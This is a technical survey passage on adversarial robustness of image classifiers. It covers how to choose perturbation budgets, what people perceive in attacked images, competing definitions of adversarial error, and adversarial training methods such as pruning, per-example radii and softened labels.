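No single radius prevents both kinds of error. Let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that turns x into a member of another class. A classifier trained with a budget below ε\*(x) may still change its prediction under harmless changes larger than ε\*(x), such as noise. A classifier that is robust beyond ε\*(x) must give the old label to some inputs of the new class. A distance would avoid both errors only if it placed every input closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another. Park and colleagues proved that the nearest-neighbour rule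 makes no errors under this condition, so finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

### What people see in attacked photographs

Researchers have usually assumed that perturbations within the customary CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 in the max norm do not change an image's true class. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption on people in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained networks of many sizes and extrapolated how robust accuracy grows with computation. Their best network reached 74% under AutoAttack, and the extrapolation levelled off near 90%. They then showed people attacked images that had fooled this network. They estimate from the answers that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original label, which would limit human accuracy to about 90% as well.

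Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that perfect robustness is impossible. This is true of a classifier that labels images as people do, but the standard definition of robustness does not require that. At 8/255, the perturbation sets of training images from different classes do not overlap, so some classifier has a robust accuracy of 1 on those images. It would still output "horse" for perturbed pictures that no longer look like horses. The agreement between the two figures of 90% is weak evidence, because the human study was small and the other figure is an extrapolation.

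How an altered image looks to people depends partly on the network under attack. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports experiments, mostly with l2 budgets, in which small changes computed from adversarially trained networks strongly altered the category that people saw. In one condition, these changes disrupted people's answers about 90% of the time. Changes computed from ordinary networks did not have this effect, probably because a robust network ignores most meaningless patterns, so an attack on it has to alter features that people also use. Benchmarks may therefore produce more images whose true class has changed as the networks they test become more robust.

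*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a similar but less formal observation at 8/255. The audience at a lecture saw attacked images with a short list of possible classes, and agreed with the attack's target label. For example, most of them classified an altered image of a house as a road. A short list makes agreement easier, so this does not show how often the class changes in general.

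Other researchers look for large changes to an input that leave a model's output the same. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes also helps against these. The MNIST results of Tramèr and colleagues suggest that it can make a model more vulnerable to them, at least when the change alters the true class.

### Four definitions of an error

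When a perturbation changes an input's true class, whether the classifier has made an error depends on which label its output is compared with. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, distinguish three definitions. If c(x) is the true class of an input x and h(x) is the classifier's prediction, an altered input x' counts as an error when h(x') differs from the original label c(x) under one definition, from the original prediction h(x) under another, and from the altered input's true class c(x') under the third. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, propose a fourth definition, which counts only changes that preserve the true class and only inputs that the classifier gets right before the attack.

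The definitions can give different results even for a single input on the number line. As before, let every negative number belong to class A and every other number to class B. The input is −0.3 and the budget is 0.5, so the attacker can reach any number from −0.8 to 0.2. The last four columns of the table show whether each of four classifiers makes an error on this input. The first three switch from A to B at 0, 0.35 and −0.1, respectively, and the fourth always outputs B.

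| An error occurs if some x' in the ball satisfies | True classes needed | 0 | 0.35 | −0.1 | Always B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h(x') ≠ c(x) | of x | yes | no | yes | yes |
| h(x') ≠ h(x) | none | yes | no | yes | no |
| h(x') ≠ c(x') | of every x' | no | yes | yes | yes |
| h(x) = c(x) = c(x') ≠ h(x') | of x and every x' | no | no | yes | no |

The first two definitions penalise the classifier that switches at the true boundary, 0. The third instead penalises the one that switches at 0.35, which outputs A at 0.2. The definition of Suggala and colleagues does not count errors at 0.2, so it penalises neither. It also assigns no adversarial error to the classifier that always outputs B, because that classifier's mistake at −0.3 already counts towards its ordinary risk.

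If no permitted change alters the true class, the first and third definitions are equivalent. The second agrees with them if the classifier is also correct on every unaltered input. When changes can alter the true class, the definitions can give very different results. Diochnos and colleagues study inputs made of random bits, where the true class is 1 only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose five bits determine the true class, but the classifier outputs 1 only if those five and 95 others are all 1. An attacker must flip about 50 bits on average to change the output, so the classifier looks very robust under the second definition. But the attacker can make it wrong with at most six flips, by changing the true class to 1 while the classifier still outputs 0.

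If every input has a single true class, the true rule never makes an error under the third or fourth definition, so overlapping balls no longer force errors. An imperfect classifier can still be very vulnerable under the third definition. For inputs of 10,000 random bits, Diochnos and colleagues show that an attacker who may flip about 117 of them can raise any classifier's error from 1% to 50%.

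Suggala and colleagues also allow random labels. They compare the classifier with a reference rule g, such as human judgement, and define the adversarial risk as

E[ max over x' in N(x) with g(x') = g(x) of loss(h(x'), g(x)) − loss(h(x), g(x)) ]

They prove that if g has the lowest possible ordinary risk, then every classifier that minimises the ordinary risk plus any multiple λ of this adversarial risk also has the lowest ordinary risk. For 0-1 loss, the adversarial risk is never negative, since the attacker can leave x unchanged, and it is zero for g. So g minimises both terms, and any classifier with the same total must have the same ordinary risk as g.

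For the two normal distributions with ‖μ‖ = 2 and σ = 1, every classifier has a standard adversarial risk of at least 15.9% at ε = 1. Under the new definition, the middle plane has an ordinary risk of 2.3% and an adversarial risk of zero. When the label of x stays fixed, Suggala and colleagues can prove a similar result only if almost no inputs lie within ε of a point that the optimal rule classifies differently.

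The theorem removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness by changing what counts as an error, but it does not provide a way to find g. For photographs, g is human judgement. A 20-step attack on 10,000 test images produces 200,000 altered images, and someone would have to check whether each still shows the same thing. Benchmarks keep the original label because it is the only true label available.

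### Sets that depend on direction

Some training methods give each example its own radius, which allows for differences between inputs, but a ball still treats all directions alike. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) instead score each change by how far it goes towards another class, and call this score Projected Displacement (PD).

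A direction u, written as a vector of length 1, is unsafe at x if moving far enough along it changes the true class. Let g(x, u) be the distance along u at which x first leaves its class. The score of a change δ is

PD(x, δ) = max over unsafe u of max(δ·u, 0) / g(x, u)

Suppose the only boundary between two classes is a plane at distance 2 from x. A change of length 2 directly towards the plane scores 1, and a change directly away from it scores 0 however long it is. A change of length 4 parallel to the plane also scores 1, because it has a component along slanted directions that reach the plane. The score is therefore conservative for parallel changes, which never alter the class.

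Muthukumar and colleagues prove that every change with a score of at most 1 preserves the true class. If the perturbation set consists of these changes, the sets for inputs from different classes never overlap, and the optimal adversarial risk is zero.

Computing the exact score requires knowing all the class boundaries, so the researchers approximate them from labelled training images:

1. From each class other than that of x, select 50 training images that are spread out over the class.
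2. Treat the direction from x to each selected image as unsafe. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this gives 49,950 directions.
3. Set g to half the distance between x and the selected image, as if the class changed at the midpoint.

With this approximation, a change scores at most 1 exactly when the altered image is at least as close to x, in l2 distance, as to every selected image of another class. The approximation therefore relies on the same assumption as the nearest-neighbour rule, which does badly on photographs. The approximate set contains every change whose l2 length is at most half the distance from x to the nearest selected image. Such a change would count as safe even if it turned a 3 into a 5, so the approximation would miss examples of the kind Tramèr and colleagues constructed if they were this small.

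In the main experiment, Muthukumar and colleagues compared PD with the max norm and with DreamSim, a neural network trained to imitate human judgements of image similarity. They applied 30 kinds of harmless corruption, such as blur, noise and compression, at five strengths to 5,000 ImageNet images. For class changes, they used the differences between pairs of images with different labels. No max-norm limit excluded the class changes without also excluding many of the harmless corruptions. DreamSim and PD, which uses no human similarity judgements, both separated the class changes from most corruptions, although strong weather effects and digital distortions scored high on both. But the class changes all replaced one photograph entirely with another, which is the easiest kind to detect, and the experiment did not include small changes that alter the class.

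Muthukumar and colleagues also tested published ImageNet models with a max-norm budget of 16/255, with and without an additional limit on PD. The limit raised the robust accuracy of the best model from 25% to 32%, and that of another from 4% to 17%. They take this as a sign that the limit excludes unsafe changes. However, any additional limit makes the set smaller and can only raise the true robust accuracy. They also ran the usual max-norm attack and then moved its result into the smaller set, which may miss errors that an attack designed for that set would find. As they write the threat model, the PD limit is also 16/255, or about 0.06, which is far below 1, the value up to which the exact score guarantees safety.

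Users can add further information to the score. For instance, if they mark the main object in a picture, the score can ignore changes to the background. In one example, this lowered the score for a background change from 1.4 to 0 and raised the score for a change to the object from 0.68 to 1.78.

### Grounds for choosing ε

The visibility of a perturbation depends on its pattern as well as its size, although many papers justify their budget by saying that people cannot see the changes. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested visibility using attacks on models that process both images and text. When participants labeled images as clean or altered, they identified 27.4% of the altered ones at a budget of 8 brightness steps and 42% at 16 steps. In a second test, participants saw images from four attacks, all with a budget of 16, and picked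 the half that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from each of two others.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey of 330 people in which the instructions used a change of 8/255 as the example of a highly perturbed image. Many benchmarks treat the same budget as imperceptible. An experiment with one attack cannot show that every perturbation in a ball is invisible, because the ball contains all patterns up to a given size. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting a picture by one pixel is hard to notice but is a large change in any of the usual norms.

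A second approach derives the budget from what attackers can do. Gilmer and colleagues cite a spam filter built to withstand misspellings of telltale words, a trick its designers had seen spammers use. The permitted changes then have a clear practical meaning, but they rarely form a ball.

Yang and colleagues and Siedel and colleagues both use half the smallest distance between classes as a reference point for the budget. Computing it requires only a labelled dataset, but perturbations within this budget can still change the true class, as the altered MNIST digits show. It is better to treat this value as the budget at which the sets of different classes begin to overlap, and to test separately with human readers when the true class starts to change.

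Most papers use the customary budgets so that their results can be compared. Two models tested at different values of ε are hard to rank, and a shared value lets researchers follow progress over the years. But the fact that a value is widely used doesn't show that it was a good choice. A curve of robust accuracy against ε still allows models to be compared at the customary budget, and it lets readers with a different purpose choose another.

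### Do real attackers face a norm limit?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product, service or system whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could detect, and found no convincing example. Papers often mention an attacker who slightly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Such an attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, without knowing any machine learning. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

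An attacker who can submit many inputs may not need to change any of them. The attacker can submit ordinary inputs and wait for an error, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. A defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs makes this attack easier. Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show that adversarial training more than doubled the share of unaltered test images the network misclassified.

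Enlarging the ball does not solve the problem either. Gilmer and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network to 0% by changing only background pixels, which left every digit readable. These changes were so large that balls containing them would also contain digits of other classes, creating conflicts, while a smaller budget would exclude the attack.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with his colleagues about how to weigh the two kinds of error. An attacker can find some adversarial examples easily and use them repeatedly, so they may matter in practice even if they are rare among all possible inputs. He suggests choosing a model based on how often attacks are likely to occur. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 10.3 percentage points without an attack and raises it by 43.5 points under attack.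 It is therefore worthwhile if attackers supply more than 10.3/(10.3 + 43.5), or about 19%, of the inputs and stay within the max-norm budget. This assumes that all errors are equally harmful.

Goodfellow also defends research on small changes as basic science that may later help with security. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy originally intended the norm ball as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, because every point near a labelled example could inherit its label. Gilmer and colleagues accept this purpose but point out that the best solutions have not carried over to other kinds of attack. Carlini and colleagues argue that a system which fails against small changes will probably fail against realistic ones too, which is still a reason to run the test. Both defences depend on a budget small enough for the labels to remain correct.

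## Training when perturbation sets conflict

Adversarial training gives every altered input its original label, even when the attacker has moved it to a point that is also in the perturbation set of an example from another class. At such a point, the two examples train the model toward different labels.

### One round of adversarial training

Training repeats three steps, usually on a small batch of examples at a time:

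1. For each example (x, y), run an attack such as projected gradient descent against the current model to find a point x' in N(x) with a high loss.
2. Compute the cross-entropy −ln p_y(x'), where p_y(x') is the probability that the model gives to the original label y at x'. Average this loss over the batch.
3. Hold the altered inputs fixed and move every weight of the model a small step in the direction that lowers the average loss.

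The next round needs a new search because the update has changed where the model is weak. Zhang and colleagues analyse an idealised version, in which the first step finds the exact worst point and each update uses the whole training set. A real attack may miss the worst point, and the model then trains on an easier input than the formula specifies.

Suppose class A has examples at −4 and 1 on the number line, class B has examples at 2 and 7, and the budget is 0.8. Only the examples at 1 and 2 conflict, because their perturbation sets overlap from 1.2 to 1.8. Suppose also that the model gives class B the probability 1/(1 + e^(−k(x − 1.5))), so it switches class at 1.5, and a larger k makes the switch more abrupt. With k = 10, the loss on the unaltered inputs 1 and 2 is 0.007 each. The attack moves 1 to 1.8 and 2 to 1.2, which raises the loss on each to 3.05.

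The model now trains on 1.8 with the label A and on 1.2 with the label B, the reverse of its outputs. The loss on each point is ln(1 + e^(0.3k)), which shrinks as k shrinks, so each update on these two examples reduces k and flattens the model's output. If they were the only data, training would end at k = 0, where the model gives each class a probability of 1/2 at every point.

Increasing k lowers the loss on the outer examples at −4 and 7. The best compromise is k ≈ 0.70, with a loss of 0.80 on each middle example and 0.04 on each outer one. A more flexible model could output 1/2 between 1.2 and 1.8 and still assign probability 1 to the correct classes of the outer examples, which would lower these losses to 0.69 and 0. The budget of 0.8 is therefore too large only for the middle pair, and the small loss on the outer pair comes from the model's rigid form. At a budget of 0.4, the perturbation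 sets do not conflict, and all four losses approach zero as k grows.

### The best prediction at a shared point

Suppose the attacker moves two examples of equal weight to the same point, where the model gives class A the probability q. The average loss is

−½ ln q − ½ ln(1 − q)

The derivative of the average loss is zero when 1/q = 1/(1 − q), so the best prediction is q = 1/2. Both examples then have a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. With q = 0.9, the A example has a loss of 0.105 and the B example has a loss of 2.303, for an average of 1.204. If the A example has a fraction w of the pair's total weight, the best prediction is q = w.

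The A example pushes the model's score for A up with strength 1 − q, and the B example pushes it down with strength q. At q = 0.9, the downward push is nine times as strong as the upward one. At q = 1/2, the pushes cancel on average, but neither is zero, so a batch containing only one of the examples still moves the model away from the optimum.

A training set with many copies of one photograph, half labelled A and half labelled B, would have the same optimum. In this sense, a conflict acts like label noise (wrong labels in the training data). But even a large network, which can memorise wrong labels on distinct images, cannot memorise two labels for the same point.

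### Label noise and robust overfitting

During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then declines, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. This is called robust overfitting. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, attribute it to copying labels from the original images to their altered versions. For example, if a typical altered image still shows its original class with probability 0.9, copying the label makes about 10% of the training labels wrong.

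This kind of noise can arise without a conflict, since an image can become ambiguous without coming near any other image in the dataset. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the share of wrong labels. Its leading term is proportional to ε × (1 − Q), where Q is the average probability of the assigned label given the unaltered image. If every original image has an unambiguous label, then Q = 1 and the bound is no longer positive, so it is uninformative for such datasets.

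Their main experiment separates the effect of the altered labels from that of the changing attack. They took 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images, altered each one once using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on this fixed collection with ordinary training. With a max-norm budget of 16/255, the network clearly overfitted. Training on the original images did not cause overfitting, nor did training on images with Gaussian noise at a nominal radius of 80/255, which made the task about as hard. In regular adversarial training, overfitting also weakened when they reduced the budget or kept only the images that an ensemble of networks classified most confidently.

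These results fit the label-noise account, but conflicts cannot have caused them, because a budget of 16/255 is about 0.063 and the closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes begin to conflict only at 0.106. The comparison with Gaussian noise also does not rule out another explanation. The attack adds patterns that resemble other classes, and a network may learn from them even if people would still give the image its original label.

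Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) propose such an alternative in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*. Classes can share features, as cars and trucks share wheels. Wheels help the network distinguish a car from a frog, but they also raise the car's score for "truck". Late in training, when the loss is low, the network can lower it further by relying less on shared features, which makes the network worse on new images.

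To measure this, Wei and colleagues recorded how much each internal feature contributes to each class's score on attacked images. They then added up the positive similarities between the contributions for different classes. On CIFAR-10, both this similarity and robust accuracy fell between the best point in training and the end:

| Max-norm training budget | Similarity, best and last | Robust accuracy, best and last |
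|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 25.6 and 9.0 | 47.8% and 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 18.9 and 8.7 | 38.7% and 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 17.5 and 8.4 | 31.3% and 28.1% |

They found a similar decline in shared features with an l2 budget of 128/255, and almost none with a max-norm budget of 2/255. They also interpret the smaller drops in accuracy at 12/255 and 16/255 as a sign that overfitting weakens at very large budgets. But as a share of the peak, the three drops are 11%, 12% and 10%, so the evidence is weak. Shared features and robust accuracy decline together in these measurements, but that does not establish that one causes the other. None of these budgets creates a conflict between CIFAR-10 training images.

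### Conflict, optimisation and capacity

The conflict graph gives the lowest loss that any model can reach on the training set. If a network's training loss is above this minimum, either the optimisation failed or the network is too limited to reach it. If the training loss is close to this minimum but the test loss is high, the network has failed to generalise.

With two equally common classes, the optimal cross-entropy is at most ln 2 (about 0.693), the loss from always outputting 1/2. A network can produce that output by setting its last layer of weights to zero, so a training loss well above 0.693 means that the optimisation has failed. In their 2021 work on cross-entropy, Bhagoji and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish the digits 3 and 7 at an l2 budget of 3.0. They changed only the activation function, the non-linear step inside each unit, so the conflicts were the same in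 every run. The training loss was 0.106 with the standard choice (ReLU), 1.056 with ELU and 13.0 with tanh.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, where their lower bound is zero, the training loss of the same architecture went to zero, so neither conflict between perturbation sets nor lack of capacity kept the network from fitting the training images. On test images, its loss was about 1, which is higher than that of a constant guess, and its robust accuracy was just above 50%. The failure of adversarial training to converge on CIFAR-10 above ε = 1.5 must have a different cause, because it occurred on the training images.

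Capacity can also be a limit. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 networks for each of four architectures on CIFAR-10, using six training methods and ten random starts. For each architecture, they counted the training images that all 60 networks misclassified when at their most robust. There were 8,979 such images for MobileNet-V2, a small network, and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10, the largest. At least one WideResNet-34-10 network therefore correctly classified at least 7,420 of the images that every MobileNet-V2 network misclassified.

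A conflict, by contrast, would remain no matter how large the network is. Lee and Chung also conclude that corrupted data cannot explain these "unlearnable" images. The counts do not establish this, because larger networks are also better at memorising wrong labels.

Their theoretical model shows how limited capacity can cause overfitting without any conflict. Most training examples carry a signal that the network can represent, while a few carry one that it cannot. The attack is too weak to erase either signal. The network first learns the signal it can represent, and its loss on those examples becomes small. The remaining examples then dominate the updates, and the network fits them by memorising their random noise. An attacker can exploit this memorised noise, and the robust error on new examples with the learnable signal rises to at least about 1/2.

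To test this on photographs, Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable images in a CIFAR-10 training set with unlearnable ones. As that share grew, ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18 produced a larger gap between robust accuracy on training images and robust accuracy on test images.

### Adversarial pruning

If conflicts do exist, the most direct remedy is to delete examples until none remain. Adversarial pruning works as follows:

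1. Find all pairs of training examples with different labels that are at most 2ε apart.
2. Delete the smallest set of examples that includes at least one member of every such pair.
3. Train a classifier on the rest.

The second step looks for a smallest vertex cover of the conflict graph. This is quick with two classes but NP-hard with three or more. In their 2020 paper, Yang and colleagues describe pruning as earlier work and cite a proof that, under certain conditions, several non-parametric classifiers (which work directly from stored examples, like the nearest-neighbour rule) approach the highest possible robust accuracy when trained on pruned data.

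A test at the original budget still includes the deleted examples. In the four-example dataset, pruning might delete the B example at 2. The nearest-neighbour rule then switches class at 4 and misclassifies only the deleted example, so its adversarial risk is 1/4, the optimum. But it misclassifies that example even without an attack, while a classifier that switches at 1.9 has the same adversarial risk and no ordinary error. Pruning can therefore lower ordinary accuracy without any benefit to adversarial risk, because it removes the example's own correct label along with the conflicting labels around it.

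At the usual budgets, pruning would delete nothing from MNIST or CIFAR-10, so it cannot fix the overfitting seen there. At an l2 budget of 3, the optimal risk for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7 is about 11%, so pruning would have to delete at least that share of those images.

### A radius for each example

Instead of deleting examples, a designer can shrink their perturbation sets. Training then minimises

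(1/n) × Σ_i max over ‖x'_i − x_i‖₂ ≤ ε_i of −ln p_{y_i}(x'_i)

where each example i has its own budget ε_i. If every ε_i is slightly less than half the distance to the nearest example of another class, no two sets of different classes meet. Adding the original ε as an upper limit leaves examples far from other classes unaffected.

Instance-adaptive training sets the radii from the model's behaviour instead. It attacks each image at slightly more than its current radius ε_i, then raises ε_i if the model still gives the correct label and lowers it if the model fails. This requires no distances between images, but it cannot distinguish a conflict from a weakness of the network. On CIFAR-10 at an l2 budget of 0.5, a distance-based rule would leave every radius at 0.5. An adaptive rule would shrink the radii of images that the network misclassifies under attack, even though there is a classifier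 that is robust on all the training images.

If no ε_i exceeds ε, the loss with individual radii is never higher than the loss at the fixed budget. A low training loss may therefore mean only that the radii are small. In the four-example dataset, a model that switches at 1.5 can reach a loss near zero when the middle pair has radii of 0.4. In a test at 0.8, an attacker can still move both middle examples across the boundary, so the adversarial risk is 1/2, twice the optimum. The model that switches at 1.9 would do better, but training with the smaller radii does not favor it.

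Margin-based training tries to move the decision boundary away from each correctly classified example. In a simple form, it minimises

Σ_i max(0, M − m_i)

where m_i is the distance from example i to the boundary and M is the largest distance worth gaining. Misclassified examples keep an ordinary training loss. The method repeatedly finds the nearest boundary point for each example and updates the model to push that point further away.

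The margins of two examples from different classes cannot add up to more than the distance between the examples, because the line between them must cross the boundary. With M = 0.8, a boundary at 1.5 gives the middle pair margins of 0.5 and 0.5, and one at 1.8 gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The objective is 0.6 in both cases. But if the model outputs A at 1.8, the boundary there protects the A example at the full budget, while the boundary at 1.5 protects neither example.

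Individual radii suit a designer who wants to keep ordinary accuracy and accepts less protection near other classes. In 2025, Wei and colleagues still listed budgets tailored to individual examples or classes as a direction for future work.

### Softened labels

A softened label replaces "A" with probabilities, such as 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. Training then minimises

−Σ_j t_j × ln p_j(x')

where t_j is the target probability for class j. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the targets. If two conflicting examples both have targets of 1/2, they no longer push the model in opposite directions.

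Bhagoji and colleagues took the targets from the conflict graph, using the optimal probabilities for each training example. At large budgets, some of these probabilities are below 1/2 for the correct class, so they imposed a minimum to avoid adding noise of their own. On dresses and sneakers from Fashion-MNIST, they then measured the cross-entropy under attack with the original labels:

| l2 budget | Original labels, training and test | Softened labels, training and test | Optimum, training |
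|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | 0.349 and 0.348 | 0.326 and 0.331 | 0.305 |
| 5.0 | 0.451 and 0.451 | 0.419 and 0.420 | 0.401 |

On the training images, softening closed about half of the gap to the optimum at the smaller budget and almost two thirds at the larger one. But these differences are small compared with the uncertainty of the attack. In the same study, a ResNet-50 had a measured training loss of 0.387 at ε = 5.0. The attack must have underestimated the loss, because no model can go below the optimum of 0.401.

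Giving one softened label to a whole ball can also discourage certainty at points where there is no conflict. In the four-example dataset, the A example at 1 conflicts only at points from 1.2 upwards, so a model can be certain at 1, but a target of 1/2 throughout the ball discourages this. Computing a separate target for each altered input can avoid the problem.

Dong and colleagues compute such targets in three steps:

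1. Train one network adversarially with the original labels.
2. Flatten or sharpen its output probabilities on each altered image and mix them with the original label. Choose the amounts that best predict the labels of attacked validation images.
3. Train a second network adversarially on these mixtures.

For CIFAR-10, the mixture weighted the first network's output by 0.8 and the original label by 0.2. The attacked validation images kept their original labels, so the procedure fits how well an altered image predicts its original label, which may no longer match what the image shows. But robustness tests also use the original label.

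They scored the networks with AutoAttack at the original max-norm budget of 8/255:

| Dataset | Labels in training | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | original | 47.4% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | softened, tuned | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | original | 24.8% | 19.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | softened, tuned | 26.4% | 26.2% |

On CIFAR-10, softening improves the final network by 7.4 percentage points, but it improves on the best network from ordinary adversarial training by only 1.7 points. Stopping ordinary adversarial training at the right time therefore gives most of the same benefit.

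Lee and Chung (2026) found that softened labels can fail when the network that supplies them, called the teacher, is too confident. They compared two robust teachers for CIFAR-10 using five training methods. One teacher was almost certain about the unlearnable images, with an average entropy of 0.059. The other had an average entropy of 1.882, where 2.303 would mean equal probabilities for all ten classes. Networks trained with the confident teacher averaged 40.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.6% with the uncertain one. Ordinary accuracy was about the same, at 84.3% and 85.1%.

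The uncertain teacher has an effect similar to pruning because its targets put little pressure on the student network to fit images that the student cannot learn. The two teachers also differ in architecture and training, so this comparison alone does not isolate the effect of uncertainty. Lee and Chung found the same pattern across a wider collection of public models. A teacher's entropy on the difficult images predicted the student's robustness, while more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students.
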